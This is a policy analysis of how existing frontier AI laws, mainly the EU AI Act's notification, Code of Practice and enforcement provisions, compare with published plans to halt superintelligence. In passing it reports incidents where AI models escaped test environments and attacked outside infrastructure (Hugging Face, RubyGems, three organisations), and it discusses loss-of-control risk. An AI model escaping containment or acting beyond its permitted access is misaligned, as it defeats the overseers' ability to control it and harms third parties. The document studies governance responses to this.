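# How far existing frontier AI laws supply the parts of a superintelligence halt

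## What do plans to halt superintelligence ask of national law?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies say they aim to, and since 2024 a few research and campaign groups have published plans to stop them. The plans differ a good deal in detail, but in all of them states act at home first, by tracking large AI projects and the hardware behind them, and in some versions by licensing or banning them. States then bind one another by treaty, and most ordinary AI stays legal throughout.

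The plans respond to a concern that a superintelligent system built with present methods could escape human control and cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI can outperform people at every task. A halt also has some public support. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), some 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly backs it.

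Many people who take the danger seriously don't want a halt. Some would regulate and license developers, some would build up society's defences first, and some would have one side race ahead while slowing its rivals down. Scher and colleagues list these alternatives and concede that, under their own approach, people would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse (though they think the present course carries more of that last risk). *From Slaves to Synths?* raises the more general objection that prohibition seldom stops a technology from spreading and may just push it underground or offshore.

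### Counting training compute

A ban on superintelligence is hard to apply unless someone can tell when a developer is about to break it. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes superintelligence as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Neither definition helps much, because by the time a regulator could prove in court that a system met it, it would be too late for the proof to be of much use.

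All three plans below rely on training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. A modern AI model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, and training is the automated process that adjusts them until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip or cluster of chips can do each second. Most laws identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, by their training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) traces this practice to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked.

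The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia, which has a rated speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, or 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. In practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s therefore do about 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second:

10^25 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^18 FLOP/s) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A developer can reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold used most often in laws and proposals, by running ten thousand good chips for a month. About 30 models had passed it by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty.

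Compute is a rough guide to danger, as the people who propose to use it acknowledge. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Scher and colleagues also cite research in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in a little over two years, and a statute with a fixed threshold of 10^25 will not cover the new model.

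The law also needs rules for counting training compute. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre would add a large model's training compute to the total for a smaller model if the large one wrote the smaller one's training data, but would leave out trial models that the developer trains and then discards. Such choices can determine whether the same model falls above or below a legal threshold.

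### Notification, filing, licence, prohibition

Lawmakers can attach different rules to a training-compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. Under a notification duty, a developer planning a training run above the threshold must tell an authority but may proceed without its consent. Under a filing duty, the developer may train without approval but must submit the finished product and wait for acceptance before offering it to the public. Under a licensing requirement, the developer needs permission before starting the run, and the authority may refuse it or later revoke it. Under a prohibition, the developer may not carry out the run and cannot apply for permission to do so.

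People often use "registration" and "licensing" interchangeably in public debate, but the difference matters greatly for a halt. Even under a perfect notification system, a developer could file every required form and still build superintelligence with the state's knowledge.

All three plans apply at least some of their controls before training, whereas most product law applies only at release. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model capable of causing a catastrophe exists, governments have to police everything people do with it as well as how developers make it, which takes far more intrusive measures. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre worries more that a company that has spent a fortune on a system will feel enormous pressure to use it, and that others will want to steal it. A recent incident, described in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, gives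 some support to the case for early controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applies only when a product reaches the public does not cover an internal test.

### Three first phases

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) sets out a plan in three phases. Phase 0, Safety, proposes laws and institutions for countries to adopt immediately, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It sets four conditions. No AI system may improve other AIs, be able to break out of the environment in which its operators run it, be "unbounded", or reach a superhuman level at general tasks. The third condition requires developers to have a safety case, which is a robust argument for why the system won't use its dangerous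 capabilities.

ControlAI has condensed this for lawmakers into a short brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written to fit any country. The brief proposes an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer needs a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. Cloud companies and data centres need a compute licence if they operate more than 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s). Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, which is approved automatically if the application adds no significant capability. The brief also turns the four conditions into prohibitions that apply even below the thresholds, so a developer can't avoid them by keeping a model small.

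The rule against AIs improving AIs has drawn the most criticism. The blogger starship006 (2024) called the plan's conditions fairly costly and said the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, its writers answered a similar complaint by saying that the rule covers only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation, and not code written by humans. A reader replied that this still describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The reader seems to be right about the scope. Scher and colleagues note that some major technology companies already say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. Where that code goes into the next model, a strict version of the rule would ban an existing industry practice. Supporters of a halt would answer that this is the practice they most want to stop.

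Aguirre instead starts from the view that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that AI tools lacking at least one of the three are manageable. In the *Appendixes*, he gives an example of how a government might begin. The US executive would ask companies, on national security grounds, to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold in ControlAI's brief. A hundred thousand H100s would take about ten months to reach that amount, and Aguirre reports that no trained system had reached it as of March 2025. The United States would press other countries to follow and could lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency. A second cap, of 10^20 FLOP/s, limits how fast anyone may run a trained model.

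Aguirre's plan differs from the others in how it enforces permission. AI chips can hold a secret cryptographic key that nobody can read out. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, uses such keys to send the chip a signed permit for a fixed amount of computation. The chip stops when it has used up the permit, and its owner has to ask for another. The governor can also check where a chip is by timing a signed reply from it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply must come from nearby. In Aguirre's first version, this regime would apply to tightly connected clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. He says in *Keep the Future Human* that current chips have the features needed for a start. He also grants that, at the national level, the arrangement looks a lot like nationalising computation, and that people will object to it over privacy and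 surveillance.

Below the caps, five risk tiers settle what a developer owes the state.

| Tier | Kind of system | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | None | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
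| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus required features such as a kill switch |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibition | Prohibition |

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, as an example of RT-1. AlphaFold beats any human at its one task but has neither generality nor autonomy. By contrast, Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong in generality and OpenAI's later o3 model as strong in intelligence. Companies now sell general models at least that capable as agents, which take many steps in the world with little oversight. Read literally, RT-3 seems to cover the leading systems of 2026, so the plan would require prior approval for them long before the 10^27 cap applied.

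MIRI's draft is a treaty, so its duties fall on states, which would have to carry them out through their own laws. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explicitly requires each party, in its first article, to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders. MIRI's draft sets much lower compute thresholds than the other plans. Developers may train freely up to 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP they need approval and must accept monitoring, and above 10^24 states must ban training. For post-training (further training of a finished model), the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP and covers models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a new training run of that size would be illegal,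 though people could keep using existing models.

The draft also requires states to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, so that illegal training on the remaining chips would be too slow to be practical. (An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing power of one H100; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) This works for training runs of the banned sizes, because sixteen H100s at 40% of rated speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It works less well for smaller runs that legally require approval, because the same machines reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. A small laboratory could finish such a run without owning enough chips to fall under monitoring, and the state would need another way to detect it.

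MIRI expects governments to adopt these measures in stages. In the first, the United States and China jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its domestic AI hardware and research. Next, they open secure channels between officials, disclose some information about their most consequential systems and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Negotiated limits on training follow once both sides have tested ways to verify them. National law would therefore need to set up registers first and add bans when the agreement is made.

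Side by side, the thresholds look like this.

| | ControlAI | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the state must know about | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Runs that need permission | Above 10^25 FLOP | Systems in RT-3 | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
| Banned runs | By capability, at any size | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware under special control | Sites above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | Clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |

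The two bans that set a numerical compute cap differ by a factor of a thousand, mostly because the caps serve different purposes. Aguirre uses the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and leaves less extreme but still dangerous systems to the tiers. Scher and colleagues rely almost entirely on the cap. They argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, that a threshold set too high could be fatal, and that better algorithms will get more capability from each FLOP by the time any treaty takes effect.

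### Eight functions

Together, the three plans would require a legal system to perform eight functions, though not every plan needs all of them from the first day.

1. A legal trigger, so that developers and officials can both tell when a duty begins. Compute thresholds are the main candidates. Scher and colleagues add a presumption to theirs: if a developer breaks the limits without authorisation, the law assumes that the aim was superintelligence. That spares a prosecutor from having to prove what the developer intended.

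2. A register of models and training runs. It has to take entries before a run starts, or it becomes a record of what already exists. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, would accept good-faith estimates every quarter at first and move towards totals that the hardware itself certifies. Under MIRI's draft the entry would include the training code and access to the data.

3. A register of chips and clusters. This is how a state checks the other register, since a developer can leave a run off a form but can't do it without hardware. ControlAI would make cloud companies track their chips and verify who their customers are. Scher and colleagues insist on finding chips that companies have already bought, because the danger depends on how many chips nobody is watching, however small a share of the total they make up.

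4. Permission before training. ControlAI's applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk and for shutting a system down. The MIRI draft is stricter about who decides: an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically at the site, have to approve the run in writing, and either can refuse.

5. Prohibition, for systems that no safety plan can redeem. It can attach to a quantity of compute, as with Aguirre and MIRI, or to a capability, as with ControlAI. A quantity is easier to enforce. A capability is closer to the actual worry, but somebody has to test for it, and the test may come after the training. MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, on the grounds that a cap on compute alone would leak a little more each year.

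6. Inspection and incident warning. Officials need a way to learn that something has gone wrong, or that a developer has lied, before the consequences arrive. MIRI's draft provides for monitoring during a run, inspections at short notice and protected channels for whistleblowers. Aguirre relies on independent audits and on readings from the chips.

7. Power to stop, with penalties. ControlAI's regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges. Aguirre would have judges order a halt to dangerous activity, and would make developers of the riskiest systems liable for any harm, whether or not anyone can show fault, with personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence. He values liability partly for its speed, since legislatures could clarify it well before a regulator was ready to work.

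8. A way to tighten limits and join other states. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a threshold that only a new statute can change will soon be out of date. ControlAI gives the power to change it to an expert board. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold overnight in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree.

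The eight functions depend on each other. A licence requirement does little if the state doesn't know who has the chips, and an inspector who finds a forbidden run needs somebody with the power to end it. A legal system could therefore supply four or five of the functions and still be unable to stop anything. It could also be closer to a halt than it looks, if it lacked only a single power that a legislature could add to existing law.

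The last function also marks the limit of what any country can do alone. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, it would have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Aguirre points out that companies can get around a local ban by moving. ControlAI agrees that countries must eventually enforce international rules, but it expects those rules to grow out of domestic ones, as countries that have legislated put pressure on the rest. For a supporter, then, the first phase is worth having even though it can't deliver a halt. Opponents can argue from the same facts that the country that moves first bears the full burden and, if nobody follows, gets a delay of a few months.

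No country has enacted the first phase of any of these plans, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, has not become law. Existing rules are narrower. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China has required companies to file generative AI models before offering them to the public since August 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. California passed a law on frontier developers in September 2025, Illinois followed in 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

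## Does the EU's notification duty create a register of frontier models?

Of the laws just listed, the EU AI Act probably comes closest to creating the register of training runs that halt plans require. Since August 2, 2025, a developer planning a large enough model for the European market has had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, often before training begins. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, receives these notices. They form a kind of register, which the public has not seen. It covers only models intended for the EU market, so a developer can train a very large model without appearing in it.

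### Which models count

The Act's rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models", which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. But they exclude a model that can only transcribe speech, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and include smaller models that are unusually versatile. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

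*Article 51* of the Act sets out a smaller class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which a model can enter in two ways. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer shows otherwise.

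The Commission can also designate a model as part of the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters (the weights), the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its performance on tests, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that autonomy and access to tools can be decisive.

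Designation lets the Commission deal with a model that is dangerous despite its modest training compute. It is much less useful for finding such a model, because a developer has no duty to notify the Commission of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so officials would have to learn about it some other way.

### When the notice falls due

The European Commission's *Article 52*, the current official text of the provision, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The two weeks run from the day the model meets the condition or, if earlier, from the day "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's preamble, a developer should know early because large training runs take a lot of planning, including setting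 aside chips.

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. A provider must notify the Commission if its estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider must track the compute it actually uses and notify the Commission if the total is later on course to exceed the threshold.

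Suppose a company plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model it means to sell in the EU. On February 1, 2027 it settles on 20,000 H100s, which at 40% of their rated speed do about 8 × 10^18 operations a second. The run will take

5 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (8 × 10^18 FLOP/s) = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1 | The company completes its estimate and knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
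| February 15 | Last day for the notice |
| March 1 | Training starts |
| March 15 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| March 29 | Last day for the notice if the duty began only at the threshold |
| May 12 | Training ends |

The rule about advance knowledge brings the deadline forward by six weeks, so in this example the Commission hears of the run two weeks before it starts, but only because the company estimated its compute early. The Commission wants companies to make that estimate before training, and the notice can follow up to two weeks later. If the company had first worked out the total on February 28, the notice would have been due by March 14, with training well under way. With 100,000 H100s the whole run would take about two weeks, so the notice could arrive when it was nearly over. A company that took the full two weeks might have trouble showing that it had acted "without delay",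 and it would be hard to believe that it had reserved 100,000 chips without knowing roughly how it would use them. Still, Article 52 doesn't guarantee that the Commission hears about a run before it starts, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply.

The notice can be short. The Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider estimated it. Providers email the notice to a dedicated AI Office address, according to a Commission announcement reposted in Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

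### Counting the compute

Providers may use any reasonable method of estimation, and the European Commission describes two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the chips achieve. This is the calculation in the example above. The second starts from the model, and for large language models of the usual design it comes to

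C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 21 trillion tokens, also comes to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Providers should generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. Using less precise arithmetic doesn't lower the total, because every operation counts the same.

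When counting a model's training compute, the Commission leaves out safety testing, experiments that only inform the engineers, and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. It also leaves out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger model. That last exclusion matters most for a halt. A company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and distil it into a small model that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model is under the threshold, so the company could sell it in the EU without notifying anyone. Aguirre's counting rule would include the large model's training, which would put the small model far over the threshold.

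The Commission also accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate. A provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took just over 10^25. An error of that size would hardly matter for a run five times the threshold, and the provider has to keep monitoring its compute use anyway.

### New versions and modified models

The European Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as a single model. If the company in the example spends another year training its model to write software and sells the result under a new name, it adds the extra compute to the model's total but does not have to notify the Commission of a new model. The Commission defends this rule as a source of legal certainty, since developers change their models constantly and nobody has found a good way to say which changes matter. As a result, a single entry in the register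 could cover several products with very different abilities.

The same approach widens the Act's grace period for older models. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to make models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025 comply with the Act. The Commission acknowledges that this period may cover a product released today if it derives from an older pre-training run.

Another company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that threshold would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. If the modification exceeds the threshold, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities,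 and the modifier has to notify the Commission.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a bigger model. But under this limit, someone could use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train the example model further without having to notify the Commission, even though a new model trained from scratch with that much compute would require notification. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit and that it may change the rule.

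### Leaving the class

A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, which can include forecasts of the model's scores on standard tests. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as ways to manage a risk that the model still presents. The provider's duties continue while officials consider the argument. If they accept it, the model is no longer classed as posing systemic risk, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

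The European Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as the leading models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might be among the most capable when it is new, while a later model with the same abilities might be ordinary enough for its provider to argue successfully that it falls below the bar. Supporters of a halt would object that a dangerous model stays dangerous after its rivals overtake it. But a register that kept every model above a fixed line would fill up with routine products, which gives regulators a practical reason to let the bar rise.

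In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. He also reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission could make the change through a delegated act, a rule it issues itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Raising the threshold would keep the list of notified models short, but MIRI wants thresholds to come down as training methods improve.

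### Who need not notify

The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of business. This includes free models and models that customers use through a chatbot, an app or a cloud service. A Californian company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and never offers it in the EU does not have to report it.

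A customer that builds the model into a European product doesn't necessarily bring the developer under the Act either. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the European Commission treats the customer as the provider instead. Ruling out EU use is expensive for a business that wants European customers, but not for a laboratory that has no product to sell.

The Act also has two exclusions for research. One covers models that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market, as explained in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The second exclusion is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify before training, because every model is still in development at that point. The Commission deals with this by expecting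 notice from companies that train, or plan to train, "with a view to placing the model on the market". The duty therefore depends partly on the developer's intentions, so a company that hasn't decided whether to sell a model, or says it hasn't, has a fair argument for waiting to notify.

Internal use is the hardest case. The European Commission regards a model as on the market if a company uses it in-house for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. In its answers to common questions, it adds the words "at least", so it may count other internal uses too.

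It's unclear whether the duty covers a model that a company uses only to develop better models. One could argue that it does because such work is essential to the company's future products, and the same argument might apply to the hidden parent in the distillation example. The published examples don't settle either case. This is probably the duty's most serious gap for a halt, because ControlAI's plan would ban AI systems that improve other AIs wherever developers use them.

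### What outsiders can see

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. As of late 2026, no official list or count of notifications appears to have been published. MIRI's figure of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025 suggests the scale, but it can't replace a count of notifications, since many of those models fall under the transitional period and some developers may not have offered theirs in Europe.

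The AI Office knows more than the public does. The European Commission says that the office has received information from providers since 2025 and has discussed compliance with them. It is hard to judge how complete this information is. In March 2026 an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi 2026). The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2, 2026. On August 29 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security, but it has not named the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

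The nearest public substitute for a register is the summary of training data that every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, gives a count from August 2026. The group found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for Sol if Sol is built on Luna, but outsiders can't tell whether it is. The summaries are also a poor guide to which models are at the frontier, because providers must publish them for much smaller models too.

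A regulator can still use a secret register, and companies have legitimate reasons to keep their plans from competitors. But secrecy means that nobody outside the Commission can spot a missing model. Other governments can't rely on the register either, and they would need to if it were ever to support an agreement between states.

### Compared with the register in *Keep the Future Human*

Aguirre's proposed register uses the same threshold as the EU but applies it to training runs, whatever the developer plans to do with the resulting model.

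| | EU notification | Aguirre's register |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an entry | A model above 10^25 FLOP that a provider places, or plans to place, on the EU market | Any training run above 10^25 FLOP |
| What it records | Estimated compute and the method of estimation | Compute, in good-faith estimates at first and later in totals certified by the chips |
| When | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Before training for systems in tier RT-2, with quarterly estimates |
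| Models kept in-house | Only for some uses | Yes |
| Chips and their locations | No | Through separate controls built into the chips |

The difference over chips affects how far officials can trust the rest of a notice. A provider that estimates training compute from its hardware will probably mention how many chips it used and for how long. One that uses the 6 × P × D formula can describe its method fully without mentioning chips, and neither provider has to say where its chips are. The Commission can ask for more information later, but Article 52 gives it no independent count of chips to check the notices against. If a company doesn't report a training run, officials have to learn about it from a whistleblower, a news report or the finished product.

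The Commission could narrow some of these gaps by itself. It can change the compute threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, and it could revise its guidelines to count parent models or to ask for the location of the data centre. A duty to report every large training run would take new legislation, because the limits to the EU market and the research exclusions are part of the Act itself.

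## What can the EU demand of a notified model, and can it stop one?

A provider that notifies the Commission of a systemic-risk model must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and, as a last resort, take the model off the European market. Lawyers disagree about how far the Commission can act against a model still in development, and the Act gives it no express power to stop a training run.

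### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act sets out these duties in general terms, without specifying how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. Nemko, a testing and certification company, notes that providers must secure the physical infrastructure as well as the model.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes into more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. A company that signs the chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which divides each risk into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and sets out the safeguards for each tier. The company also sends the Commission a Model Report for each new model, normally before release, with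 its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable.

Signatories must examine four risks every time. Halt plans are mainly about one of them, loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. The other three are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

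Signatories also promise not to continue developing, releasing or using a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess it again. Because the promise covers development, a company might have to stop training to keep it. The company should get some warning, because the Code also calls for lighter tests at set points during development, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount. But each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the Code sets no capability level at which all of them must stop.

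Security matters to a halt because no regulator can recall stolen weights. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code's measures against theft and unauthorised access include multi-factor authentication and strict control of accounts and devices. They apply throughout the model's life. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires a provider to assign four responsibilities for risk within the company (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power.

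The deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

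Companies' record of reporting so far is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' attacks on outside organisations before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. But OpenAI failed to file the report the Act required after its models escaped a test environment in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has acknowledged this failure, as Soares (2026) recounts in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

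### Signatories and everyone else

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Article 55 still binds Meta, but Meta has to show compliance in some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will enjoy more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The larger difference for a halt is that Meta, unlike the signatories, has not promised to stop when a risk becomes unacceptable. To hold Meta to that standard, the Commission would have to argue that Article 55's duty to mitigate risk already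 implies a duty to stop. It might need the same argument against a signatory that broke its promise, because the Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching a voluntary code.

### From an alert to a recall

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with providers the European Commission's first tool of choice, and says the Commission may use its formal powers when dialogue falls short.

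The mildest formal step is a "qualified alert" about a model, which the scientific panel can send to the Commission under Article 90. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of members must approve an alert, and that it must identify the provider and give facts and reasons. An alert imposes nothing on the provider, but it gives the Commission grounds to use its stronger powers. It can also come from people with no product to sell or diplomatic relations to protect.

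Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a provider. In each request, the Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose, what it wants and by when, and the possible fines.

If the answers are inadequate, or the panel has raised an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or other technical means, including source code. Before requiring access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

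Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, mitigate a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall it. A provider can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

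The EU can enforce all of these powers with fines under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that refuse information or access. Mondaq applies the 3% maximum to those refusals too, which matches Article 101 as the EU adopted it in 2024.

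When a company builds an AI system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can also inspect the company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq. But these powers concern the finished system, so it isn't obvious that an inspector could use them to look into the training of the next model.

### Can any of this reach a training run?

The Commission thinks that much of the law can apply before a model is offered in the EU. It told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's "large pre-training run until its retirement". In October 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. That April, when Anthropic was not yet offering its cybersecurity models in the EU, he had said in RTÉ's *Anthropic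 talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* that the company's commitment to the Code still obliged it to assess and mitigate the risks of such services.

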